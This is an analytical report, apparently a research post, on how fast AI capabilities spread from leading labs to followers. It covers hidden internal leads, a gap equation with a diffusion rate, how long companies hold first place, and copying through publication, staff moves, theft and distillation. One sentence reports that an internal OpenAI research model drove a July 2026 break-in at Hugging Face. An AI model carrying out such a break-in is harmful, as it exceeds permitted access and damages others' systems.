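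Kimi K3's hacking results show how much the measured lag can depend on the starting date. If its single success in the 32-step simulated attack counts as matching Mythos Preview, its lag was 142 days from when Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally, 100 days from the announcement, or 37 days from the release of Fable 5. None of these figures subtracts Moonshot's own delay in releasing Kimi K3, and the 142-day figure assumes that the February version of Mythos Preview could already complete the attack.

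The effect of withholding also depends on how the follower makes progress. The seven-month example assumes that the follower does its own research, so the leader's delay changes only what outsiders see. But a follower that relies on distillation cannot start copying a model until it has access. Suppose it always catches up four months after the leader's release. If the leader delays release by three months instead of one, the measured lag stays at four months, but the true lead grows by two.

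### How large the hidden lead could be

AI companies have good reasons to keep their best models internal. An internal model can speed up its owner's research, and rivals cannot distil it. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which 20 researchers gave a clear view on whether companies would release models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep these models internal, and only 20 percent expected a public release.

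One researcher expected companies to train a large model, never release it, and sell cheaper models distilled from it. The formula doesn't work in that case, because the large model has no release date. Its developer could release every smaller model immediately and still have a large hidden lead.

Companies keep some models internal for a while. OpenAI identified an internal research model, IM1, as the main driver of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Epoch's table lists Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician as unreleased and gives it no score. These cases don't show how far unreleased models are ahead of public ones.

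Developers could supply that evidence. Anthropic already has an internal version of the ECI, so it could publish the scores of its unreleased models and the dates when its staff began using them.

The argument for a short hidden lead is based on competition. Buck argues that it would now be too risky for OpenAI to hold back a leading model for seven months, as it did with GPT-4, because its rivals are much closer. The interviewed researchers also mentioned pressure to earn money from new models, leaks by employees and a culture of boasting about results.

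Buck guesses that working inside a leading AI company is worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future, and says the median answer from company employees he asked was similar. His guess covers all the information that would help someone make AI safer, including how companies train their models and whether their managers are trustworthy, so it is not an estimate of release delay. Buck doubts that employees now learn about new capabilities much earlier than outsiders do.

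Events in April support the argument from competition. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public, but OpenAI released GPT-5.5, whose hacking ability had also jumped, 58 days after Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally. In estimates of America's lead over China, the leader's delay ends when any American company releases an equally capable model. If GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Mythos Preview, the right delay is 58 days rather than the 105 that passed before Fable 5.

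Competition does less to shorten the kinds of delay that became common in 2026. A company that fears losing customers may release a model sooner, but it cannot overrule a government order. Anthropic also accepted long delays for safety reasons despite strong rivals, and Amodei writes that several times the company has given up "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission.

A modeller can start from the measured lag of six months and assume that the follower holds its models for two weeks before release. If the leader holds its own for four weeks, the true lead is about six and a half months. If the leader holds them for 105 days, the true lead is about nine months. Six and a half months seems more likely for an ordinary model, and nine months is a sensible value to test for a model that its developer or government considers dangerous.

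The hidden part could grow if one company used its own models to pull clearly ahead. Buck points out that such a company would be under less pressure to release anything. Each week of delay would also hide more progress. At METR's latest doubling time, a 105-day delay hides a 94 percent increase in the length of task a model can do, compared with 41 percent at the old doubling time.

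## Why a steady gap does not show how fast capabilities spread

Epoch AI's averages put open-weight models seven points behind closed ones up to October 2025 and eight points behind in early 2026, so the gap looks fairly steady. A follower can stay this close without copying anything if its own research is as fast as the leader's, so a modeller can't infer from the steady gap alone that followers are copying quickly.

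### The gap equation

In the simplest model of a race with imitation, the leader gains *a* points a year on a capability index. The follower gains *b* points a year from its own research, plus φ times the gap by imitation, where φ is the diffusion rate. If *g* is the gap, then

yearly change in *g* = *a* − *b* − φ*g*.

The difference *a* − *b* widens the gap because the leader does faster research. The term φ*g* narrows it, and does so more strongly when the gap is wide, because the follower then has more to copy. A small gap therefore grows and a very large one shrinks. The gap settles where the two effects cancel, at

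*g* = (*a* − *b*)/φ.

Suppose the leader releases an unusually good model and pushes the gap above its steady level. The wider gap gives the follower more to copy, so the extra distance shrinks. After *t* years, a share e^(−φ*t*) of it remains, which gives a half-life of ln 2/φ, or about 0.69/φ years. This half-life depends only on φ, while the steady level also depends on the research speeds *a* and *b*.

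If φ is 1 and neither side does any research, imitation closes 63 percent of the gap in the first year. The follower starts at a pace that would close the whole gap in a year, but the pace falls as the gap shrinks. To close half the gap in a year, φ has to be 0.69. The equation also assumes that copying brings gradual progress, unlike the imitation term *h* in the growth model of Aghion and colleagues, where one success closes the whole gap.

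### Three ways to be eight points behind

In each of the three cases below, the leader gains 15 points a year, close to the 14 that Epoch measures, and the gap is eight points. The cases are illustrations, since nobody has measured *b* or φ.

| Case | Follower's own research (*b*) | Diffusion rate (φ) | Gap | Gap one year after imitation stops | Time for a shock to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
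| A | 7 | 1 | 8 | 16 | 8 months |
| B | 13 | 0.25 | 8 | 10 | 2.8 years |
| C | 15 | 0 | 8 | 8 | Never |

In case A, the follower's own research is less than half as fast as the leader's, and copying makes up the remaining eight points a year. In case B, the follower's research is nearly as fast as the leader's, and copying adds only two points a year. In case C, the follower does research as fast as the leader and copies nothing, so it stays eight points behind because it started eight points behind. A starting gap of three or 20 points would have stayed the same too.

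Past scores look the same in all three cases. Both sides gain 15 points a year, so their trend lines are parallel, and the backward lag is always 8/15 of a year, or 6.4 months. If nothing ever disturbed the gap, no one could tell the cases apart, even with perfect benchmarks and decades of data. An eight-point gap shows only that *b* = 15 − 8φ, so the diffusion rate φ could be anything from zero to about 1.9, the value at which the follower does no research of its own.

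A modeller therefore can't work out the diffusion rate, φ, from an average lag alone. They also need to know what share of the follower's progress comes from copying. When the gap is steady, φ equals that share divided by the backward lag in years. In Gan's example, the assumed share is 81 percent and the lag is half a year, so φ is about 1.6 and a shock to the gap would halve in about five months.

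Preventing imitation doubles the lead within a year in case A but has no effect in case C, so the decision whether to protect a lead this way depends heavily on which case applies. How long a leader can pause also depends on the case.

### Recovery after a jump

A sudden jump by the leader should distinguish the cases, because a follower that relies on copying speeds up when it has more to copy. Suppose the leader gains four extra points overnight, which widens the gap from eight points to 12. The follower's speed rises from 15 points a year to 19 in case A and to 16 in case B, and doesn't change in case C. Six months later, the gap is 10.4 points in case A, 11.5 in case B and 12 in case C.

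Cases A and B then differ by only 1.1 points, which is less than the error in the scores. In Epoch AI's September table, the 90 percent range is 154.7 to 159.7 for Kimi K3 and 159.3 to 165.8 for Claude Fable 5. If the two errors are independent, the gap has a standard error of about 2.5 points, and telling case A from case B would take about 20 separate jumps of this size. Waiting longer helps only a little, because the difference between the cases peaks at 1.9 points after 22 months, and by then the leader will have jumped again several times.

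Cloutier and colleagues argue that the gap moves in cycles. One company makes an advance and pulls ahead, then its rivals work out what it did and catch up. But they measured catch-up times, which are much weaker evidence about copying than the speed at which the gap returns to normal.

Suppose the leader jumps six points from a steady gap of eight. The follower reaches the leader's new level after 8.7 months in case A, 10.3 in case B and 11.2 in case C. Even a follower that copies nothing reaches it within a year, because its own research continues. Cloutier and colleagues' figure of 8.5 months for reasoning models is closest to case A. But the gap before the reasoning-model jump was not eight points, and the catch-up time was much shorter on other tests.

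Their finding that catch-up times have halved from period to period doesn't show that imitation has become faster either. According to Epoch AI, the frontier gained six points a year before reasoning models and has gained 14 a year since. A follower moving at the frontier's speed needs 16 months to cover eight points at the old speed and about seven months at the new one. Faster research on both sides could therefore explain much of the change even if φ stayed constant.

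The biggest recovery in Epoch's data has the same problem. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the best open-weight model, Meta's LLaMA-65B, was 16.5 points behind. By 23 July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, the gap to the best closed model was 1.0 point. Over those 16 months, the best open-weight score rose by 19.3 points and the best closed score rose by 3.8.

Rapid copying could explain this. If open-weight developers' own research was only as fast as closed developers', a φ of about 2 would have closed the gap on time. But open-weight developers would also have closed it without copying if their own research had added 14 points a year. They may have had easier gains left to make, or closed developers may have been working on other goals. For example, Cloutier and colleagues say that OpenAI built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to make GPT-4 cheaper and faster rather than smarter.

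Real gaps also don't shrink smoothly. On the day of its release, DeepSeek-R1 cut the gap that o1 had opened from 9.6 points to 3.0. The date of a recovery therefore depends partly on when the follower chooses to release a model. Measurement error adds a bias because it can look like imitation. If luck inflates a leading model's score, the measured gap is too wide, and it narrows when later models have ordinary luck, as though the follower had caught up.

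### How many episodes there are

Epoch's September table contains 18 models that had the highest score when they came out, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Open-weight models had matched 15 of them on central score by 1 September. The gaps lasted from 71 to 497 days, with a median of about six months.

The 15 gaps are a much smaller sample than they seem, because just seven open-weight releases ended them all. Llama 3.1 405B passed four former leaders on one day, and Kimi K3 passed three. The gaps also overlap. On 1 January 2026, the six gaps that began with o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro were all open. A single event, such as a shortage of chips or a strong new model from Moonshot, would have changed all six.

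Few of these episodes began with a clear jump. After GPT-4, only o1-mini, o1 and GPT-5.5 Pro beat the previous record by more than three points, and no open-weight model had matched GPT-5.5 Pro by September. So there are at most seven separate recoveries, and only two followed a clear jump. Telling case A from case B would take about 20 recoveries.

yaroslavvb's longer list uses a different index, Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, and has 23 open-weight models that each beat every earlier open-weight model. These are advances by the follower, though, and most did not come after a jump by the leader.

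More frequent releases may not solve the problem, because each one disturbs the gap before the follower has recovered from the last. Cloutier and colleagues find that OpenAI and Anthropic together released a leading model every 51 days on average in the current period, compared with every 120 days in the reasoning period and every 213 days before that. The record is also short compared with the slower half-lives. From March 2023 to September 2026, a shock would have had time to halve five times in case A but only once in case B.

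### Comparing domains

Some abilities should be easier to copy than others. A follower can collect a closed model's answers to mathematics problems and check them automatically. Hacking skills are harder to copy if the leading models refuse hacking requests or are available only to selected partners. If *a* − *b* is the same in two domains, the gap equation implies that the domain with twice the diffusion rate has half the gap.

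This comparison gives only the ratio of the two diffusion rates. Gaps of four and eight points fit φ values of 2 and 1 or of 0.5 and 0.25 equally well. The most useful domain would be one where followers couldn't copy at all, because the gap there would widen by *a* − *b* each year. If that difference were the same in other domains, a researcher could divide it by the steady gap in each to find φ.

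Developers also put different amounts of work into different domains, which changes *a* and *b*. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra led 166 to 164 on the general index but trailed 164 to 167 on the software index. OpenAI probably trailed in software because Anthropic has concentrated on it, not because software capabilities are hard to copy.

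The comparison is hard to make for hacking. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give Z.ai's GLM-5.3 a score of 160 on Epoch's hacking index, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both score 171. This 11-point gap is wider than the eight points by which open-weight models trailed in general ability that spring. Taken literally, the two gaps would imply a diffusion rate about 27 percent lower for hacking than for general ability. But a point may not mean the same on both indices, some of the hacking scores come from only a few tests, and closed developers may have worked harder on hacking.

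### Changes in access

If imitation suddenly stopped, the gap would start to widen at a rate of φ times its size, which is eight points a year in case A, two in case B, and zero in case C. Dividing that rate by the size of the gap would therefore give φ, even if *b* were unknown. A sudden opening of access would work the same way in reverse.

The gap has to widen for a long time before anyone can be sure that it is widening. With a standard error of 2.5 points, a widening of five points would be fairly convincing, but that takes seven and a half months in case A and two and a half years in case B. The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 lasted only 19 days, so even if it had stopped all imitation, the gap in case A would have widened by only 0.4 points. Followers could also still use closed models from other companies during the withdrawal.

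A longer interruption would still be hard to interpret. If a closed developer blocked distillation, its rivals could keep reading its papers and hiring its staff, so the result would measure only one form of copying. A follower that expected the restriction could collect model outputs in advance, or raise *b* by moving people to its own research. Limits on chips are even less suitable for measuring φ, because they also slow the follower's own research.

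The best available test would be a restriction that came without warning, affected some followers but not others, and lasted at least a year. Changes in the leader's speed affect both groups, so comparing the groups would remove the effect of those changes. No restriction since 2023 has met all these conditions.

### How long companies stay in first place

Lead persistence is easier to study than the diffusion rate because researchers can directly observe when a lead ends. They can use survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after a diagnosis. A lead begins when a company takes first place and ends when a rival passes it.

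Epoch AI has counted how long each model stayed at the top of the ECI. GPT-4 stayed for 352 days, o1 had the second-longest stay at 98 days, and the median for the 17 leading models since GPT-4 is about seven weeks. But a company keeps its lead when it replaces its own model. In Epoch's September table, the top model changed 17 times, and in eight of those cases one OpenAI model replaced another. Counting consecutive models from the same company as one lead gives ten leads.

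| Company | Took first place | Days in first place |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 352 |
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 200 |
| Google | 31 March 2025 | 16 |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 216 |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 180 |
| Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | 84, unfinished on 1 September |

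The Kaplan–Meier estimate is the standard way to include the unfinished lead. Each time a lead ends, one multiplies the running survival chance by 1 − 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of leads known to have lasted at least that long. The unfinished lead counts in *n* up to day 84 and then drops out. By this estimate, a lead has a 50 percent chance of lasting more than 100 days and a 25 percent chance of lasting more than 200.

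These averages combine companies whose leads lasted for very different lengths of time. OpenAI's leads lasted between 72 and 352 days, and it held first place for 80 percent of the period. Google's two leads lasted 39 days in total. A modeller who gave every company the same chance of losing its lead each month would underestimate how long OpenAI's leads last and overestimate how long Google's do.

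The estimate also depends on tiny differences in score. Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's long lead by scoring 0.3 points higher, a margin far smaller than the uncertainty in either score. If a rival had to score at least one point higher to end a lead, OpenAI's first lead would last 464 days instead of 352, only seven leads would remain, and the median lead would rise from 84 days to 200.

Updates to the index can also create or remove leads. In the data behind Epoch's count of leading models, GPT-5.5 Pro still led Fable 5 by 161.3 points to 161.0, but in the September table Fable 5 led by 162.5 to 161.7. Epoch's May data shows Google in first place for two weeks in February 2026, but the September table does not.

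First place has kept changing hands. GPT-6 Astra ended Anthropic's lead in the autumn, and by late October it was level with Claude Opus 5.5 at 169 points, according to Mantell and Stewart. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) listed those two newer models as the top two on the ECI.

Other indices rank the companies differently. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) shows that GPT-6 Astra scored lower on that index than both Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. A company can therefore take the lead on one index without ever leading on another.

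Frequent turnover in the lead isn't evidence of fast imitation. Two companies that never copied each other would still take turns leading if their research was equally fast and they released models in alternate months. Turnover can be used to estimate how long a company can expect to stay first, which some race models need, but not to estimate φ.

### Companies and countries

The United States' lead over China has lasted much longer than any company's lead. No Chinese model has ever held first place in Epoch's September table, so the American lead had lasted 1,267 days by 1 September and had not ended. This is a single observation, which is not enough to estimate how long such leads typically last.

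America's short unbroken record in first place rules out little about its risk of losing that position. Even if the risk were a constant 58 percent a year, there would still be a 5 percent probability of seeing no loss in three and a half years. This calculation ignores the size of America's lead, which makes an immediate loss less likely.

A country's lead lasts longer than a company's partly because it doesn't depend on any one company. When Anthropic took the lead from OpenAI in June 2026, America stayed ahead. If one American company paused for six months, its American rivals might soon pass it, and the country's lead over China would depend on how far ahead those rivals were.

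The gaps also differ in size. When first place passed between American companies, the new leader was usually ahead by less than three points, so one good release was enough. On 1 September, the best Chinese model needed 5.2 more points just to match Fable 5.

Copying may also work differently across borders. American companies can hire one another's staff and buy similar chips. Chinese developers face American export controls, but they can still read published research and train on the outputs of American models. A modeller can't assume that capabilities spread between OpenAI and DeepSeek at the same rate as between OpenAI and Anthropic, and the record of who held first place doesn't measure either rate.

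## Imitation through publication, staff moves and distillation

Researchers can't infer the diffusion rate from past gaps, but they can study how developers copy one another. A developer can read what a rival publishes, hire its staff, steal its files or train a model on the outputs of the rival's models. Evidence about each method gives some idea of how much of a follower's progress could come from copying.

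### Earlier measurements

Mansfield surveyed 100 American manufacturers for *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985). Rivals usually learned of a company's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. They generally knew in detail how a new one worked within about a year.

A rival may know how a product works and still be unable to make it. In *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner studied 48 new products and found that imitators spent on average about 65 percent as much as the innovator and took about 70 percent as long. At that rate, a follower would take about eight months to copy a model that took the leader a year to develop.

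*Understanding the Diffusion of Large Language Models* (Cottier, 2022) is a similar study of AI that followed models like GPT-3. OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020. Meta released OPT-175B, a deliberate replication, 23 months later, in May 2022. OpenAI had published a detailed paper, so the ideas were available from the start. Cottier found that the main obstacle was getting enough computing power, followed by engineering expertise.

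The drop from those 23 months to today's lag of about six does not show that copying has become four times as fast, because few companies wanted to spend millions of dollars on a language model in 2020 and many do now.

### From o1 to R1

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days later. OpenAI revealed very little about how o1 worked. Its announcement said it had trained the model with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers, and included graphs showing that scores rose with more of this training and with more time to think. It did not publish the training method, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users.

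Rivals therefore learned that the approach worked, and roughly how the benefits grew, but not how to do it. Knowing that an idea works is valuable because a company can then commit its best people to it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, which more runners managed after the first had shown it was possible. Its other example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came fairly close to reproducing it within seven months, although little information was public.

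DeepSeek published GRPO, the reinforcement learning method it later used for R1, seven months before o1-preview came out in September 2024. By 20 November, 69 days after o1-preview, it had a preview of its own reasoning model online. DeepSeek therefore had something similar working in less than the 130 days between o1-preview and R1, although the research took longer than that.

Other Chinese companies released reasoning models at about the same time. Alibaba released one in November 2024, and Moonshot presented Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1. None of them had a full published method to follow. This suggests that companies with strong base models needed little more than the news that reasoning models worked, though some might have developed them without it.

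DeepSeek could also have trained on OpenAI's answers. When *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025, DeepSeek told the journal's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train its base model contained some AI-written text. According to Just Security, OpenAI made a broader accusation in a February 2026 memo to a congressional committee, alleging that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of American models for distillation. Both accounts could be true, since the memo doesn't establish what R1 was trained on.

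### What R1's published method did for others

DeepSeek published R1's weights and a paper explaining how it had trained the model. The method, GRPO, has the model answer the same question several times and gives each answer a reward *r*, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then strengthens or weakens each answer according to its advantage,

*A* = (*r* − mean reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards.

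If one answer in four is right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. The method was cheap to try because it needs no human-written reasoning and no second model to judge how promising a half-finished answer is. In DeepSeek's simplest experiment, this training raised the base model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 15.6 to 71.0 percent.

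But the R1 paper left out some of what a follower needed. Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University tried its method on a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, for which DeepSeek had reported 47 percent on AIME. *DAPO* (2025) reports that their first attempt reached only 30 percent and that they needed several changes to the method to reach 50 percent. They published these results in March 2025, two months after R1, so in this case a capable team needed about two months to work out what the R1 paper didn't explain, and later teams could read its solution.

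Willison (2025) quotes Lambert's estimate that many Chinese companies took only six months to get roughly level with the best open-weight models. Some had started developing such models only after DeepSeek's success. The best open-weight models were themselves several months behind the best closed ones, so the six months can't be used as the time needed to catch OpenAI or Anthropic.

Leaders can also use what followers publish. OpenAI and Google had full access to DeepSeek's methods, and Epoch AI points out that a trick that helps both sides equally doesn't change the gap. In the gap equation, publishing such a trick raises the leader's speed *a* and the follower's speed *b* by the same amount, so a paper can narrow the gap only if it helps followers more. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, suggests that publication may matter most within China, where companies deliberately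 build on one another's work. A good idea can then reach every Chinese developer without bringing any of them much closer to the American frontier.

### Staff moves

A researcher who changes jobs can pass on things that never appear in papers, such as which experiments failed and how to keep a large training run stable. The new employer has access to this knowledge as soon as the researcher arrives, though it becomes outdated as the old employer develops newer methods.

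The venture capital firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that 80 percent of Anthropic's employees stayed for at least two years, compared with 67 percent of OpenAI's. OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI. If a third of OpenAI's staff leave within two years, its American rivals have many chances to learn from it. Lambert adds that people in Silicon Valley accept that researchers discuss technical secrets with friends after work.

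Far fewer people seem to carry knowledge from American companies to Chinese ones. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (2025), Zegart and Johnston traced the careers of about 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China, and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution. Higher pay draws researchers toward American companies. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. It also estimates that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

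These figures count people, and nobody has measured how much a new employee raises a company's scores. Measuring this would require comparing companies that hired from a leader with similar companies that did not. Even that comparison would tend to exaggerate the effect, because companies that can attract such people are usually stronger already. Staff moves are a good reason to assume faster copying between two American companies than between an American and a Chinese one, but they don't provide an estimate of either speed.

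### Theft

There is even less evidence about theft. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. The files mainly described Google's AI chips and the systems that run its supercomputers. They might help a rival build a data centre, but would not give it a finished model.

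Prosecutors dated the first copying to May 2022, almost two years before the indictment. Any list of known thefts will therefore omit recent ones and any that nobody discovers. One prosecution isn't enough to estimate how often theft happens.

Stolen weights would also differ from the other channels by closing the whole gap at once, at least for anyone with the hardware to run the model. Theft therefore resembles Aghion and colleagues' *h* more than a diffusion rate, and a modeller should include it as a separate event with its own assumed probability.

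### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer sends questions to a strong model, the teacher, and trains another model, the student, on the answers. The student learns to predict each answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. For a question *x* and an answer made of the tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, training reduces

loss = −Σ log *q*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁),

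where *q* is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. If the student gives that token a 10 percent chance, the token adds 2.3 to the loss. If it gives a 50 percent chance, the token adds 0.7. Lowering the loss therefore makes the student more likely to write what the teacher would have written.

Distillation takes little compute because the student model learns something from each token of, say, a 5,000-token solution, while simple reinforcement learning on the same problem provides feedback only on whether the final answer was right. The student also doesn't have to find a good solution by trial and error, since the teacher has already done so.

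Distillation works better when a developer owns the teacher model, because the developer can see the probabilities the teacher gives to all possible next tokens and can have the teacher correct the student's own attempts token by token. In a test that Alibaba reported in 2025, one of its small Qwen3 models scored 55.0 percent on AIME 2024 after ordinary distillation and 74.4 percent with this correction added. Reinforcement learning from the same starting point reached 67.6 percent and took ten times as much computation as the correction. A rival using a closed model usually sees only the text of the answers, so results from a company's own teacher and student can overstate what an outsider would gain.

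### How much ability the student gains

Evidence from 2023 suggested that distillation copied style better than ability. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues trained open models with up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70 percent of these models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge and programming, the training closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT. It made the models' answers sound confident and well organised, but they often contained factual errors.

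The imitators did improve on one test when the researchers trained them on ChatGPT's answers to similar questions. Distillation could transfer a narrow skill if the training data covered it, but broad improvement seemed to require a better base model.

DeepSeek got much stronger results in 2025 by training several of Alibaba's and Meta's models on about 800,000 examples, most of them step-by-step reasoning that it had produced while developing R1. The table shows the results for Alibaba's models.

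| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning instead of R1's examples. It scored 47.0 percent on AIME, compared with 72.6 percent for the version distilled from R1. This is some of the clearest evidence that distillation can transfer real ability, because the two models were the same size and differed mainly in their training.

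The two studies are fairly consistent. DeepSeek's student models had stronger base models, and their training data concentrated on problems with answers a program could check. They lost more on GPQA, a test of advanced science, than on the easier MATH problems. The smallest student's 33.8 percent on GPQA is not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. Training on worked reasoning seems to improve how a student uses its existing knowledge, but to add much less new knowledge.

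The gap equation assumes that a follower copies more when it is further behind. But if a weak base model limits what a student model can learn, a follower that falls very far behind might copy less. The diffusion rate may then be accurate for gaps of the size seen so far but too high for much larger ones.

### The reports of 2026

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers. In a June letter to two senators, Anthropic accused Alibaba of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities. Freifeld (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* that the alleged campaign used almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

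| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |
| Alibaba | More than 28.8 million |

Outsiders have not verified these counts. The counts also cover different periods, as SCSP, an American think tank that studies technology and national security, notes in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026). Anthropic has a commercial interest in the subject and uses the reports to argue for export controls. It attributed the first three campaigns to the companies with "high confidence", partly because technical records matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

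Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, or about 7,700 per exchange. That total is large enough to matter, because the models distilled from R1 needed only about 4 billion. If the other companies' exchanges were as long, Moonshot would have collected about 26 billion tokens, Alibaba about 220 billion and DeepSeek little more than one billion.

The number of exchanges with Claude is a poor measure of how much each company gained. MiniMax had almost four times as many as Moonshot, yet Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K2.6 were each the best open-weight model on Epoch's index when they were released. Companies also used Claude for different things. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning, and one such exchange might be worth more or less than a long worked solution.

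The report on MiniMax contains the best evidence about speed. Anthropic detected the campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected almost half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A follower can therefore begin copying a released model almost immediately, and most of the delay comes from training its own model and preparing it for release.

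On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and CISA issued a joint advisory that, according to MeriTalk, accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The six were Anthropic's original four plus StepFun and Z.ai. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation as groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) quotes the ministry's argument that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation.

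By October, Anthropic had attributed distillation campaigns to seven Chinese developers. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI. A race model needs that number, but measuring it would require training the same model with and without the collected answers, which only the accused companies could do.

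### The accusation against Moonshot

The dispute became a matter between governments after Moonshot released Kimi K3. On 22 July 2026, six days after the release, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop the model. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that the government had "information" to that effect. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman thought it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had copied OpenAI's.

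China's Ministry of Commerce denied the accusation in a statement translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). The ministry said that the American officials had no evidence and that many American companies distil Chinese models. It also argued that distillation was an unlikely explanation because the interval between the release of American models and Chinese ones was very short.

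The dates give some support to this last argument. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, 37 days before Kimi K3 appeared. The American government's order kept customers from using it for 19 of those days. If Moonshot had started only when the model returned on 1 July, it would have had 15 days to collect answers, train on them and release the result.

But Fable 5 was also available for three days in June, before the restriction on 12 June (eWeek, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, 2026). At the 640,000 exchanges a day that Alibaba's alleged campaign averaged, Moonshot could have collected 1.9 million answers in those three days, more than twice the number of examples DeepSeek used to train the smaller models distilled from R1. That left time to use Fable 5 in the last stage of Kimi K3's training, but not to train a model of that size from the start, so most of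 K3's training must have happened earlier.

OpenAI made its own accusation on 30 September. Downing (2026), in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, reports 16,000 requests from 4,000 accounts that tried to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence of the link to Moonshot. The requests might have been useful, because OpenAI normally hides its models' full reasoning, but they number about 2 percent of the examples used to train R1's students. Even if the link is real, a campaign of that size is unlikely to explain much of Kimi K3's general ability.

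### Can copying make up for less computing power?

Epoch AI examined whether a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power could keep up by using it more efficiently. It considered three ways to do so: inventing better methods, copying the leader's methods or training on the leader's outputs.

Epoch doubts that invention favours the smaller company. A shortage of computing power encourages efficiency, and DeepSeek has produced important new methods, but testing ideas also takes computing power, and richer companies can hire more of the best researchers. Copying methods doesn't favour the smaller company much either, because knowledge flows in both directions. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day the leader released it would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving during that time.

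Followers' spending also suggests that they can't simply copy leaders. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, the company behind Z.ai, use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs. They could have skipped most of those experiments if they had learned everything about how to train the model from a leader's papers and former employees.

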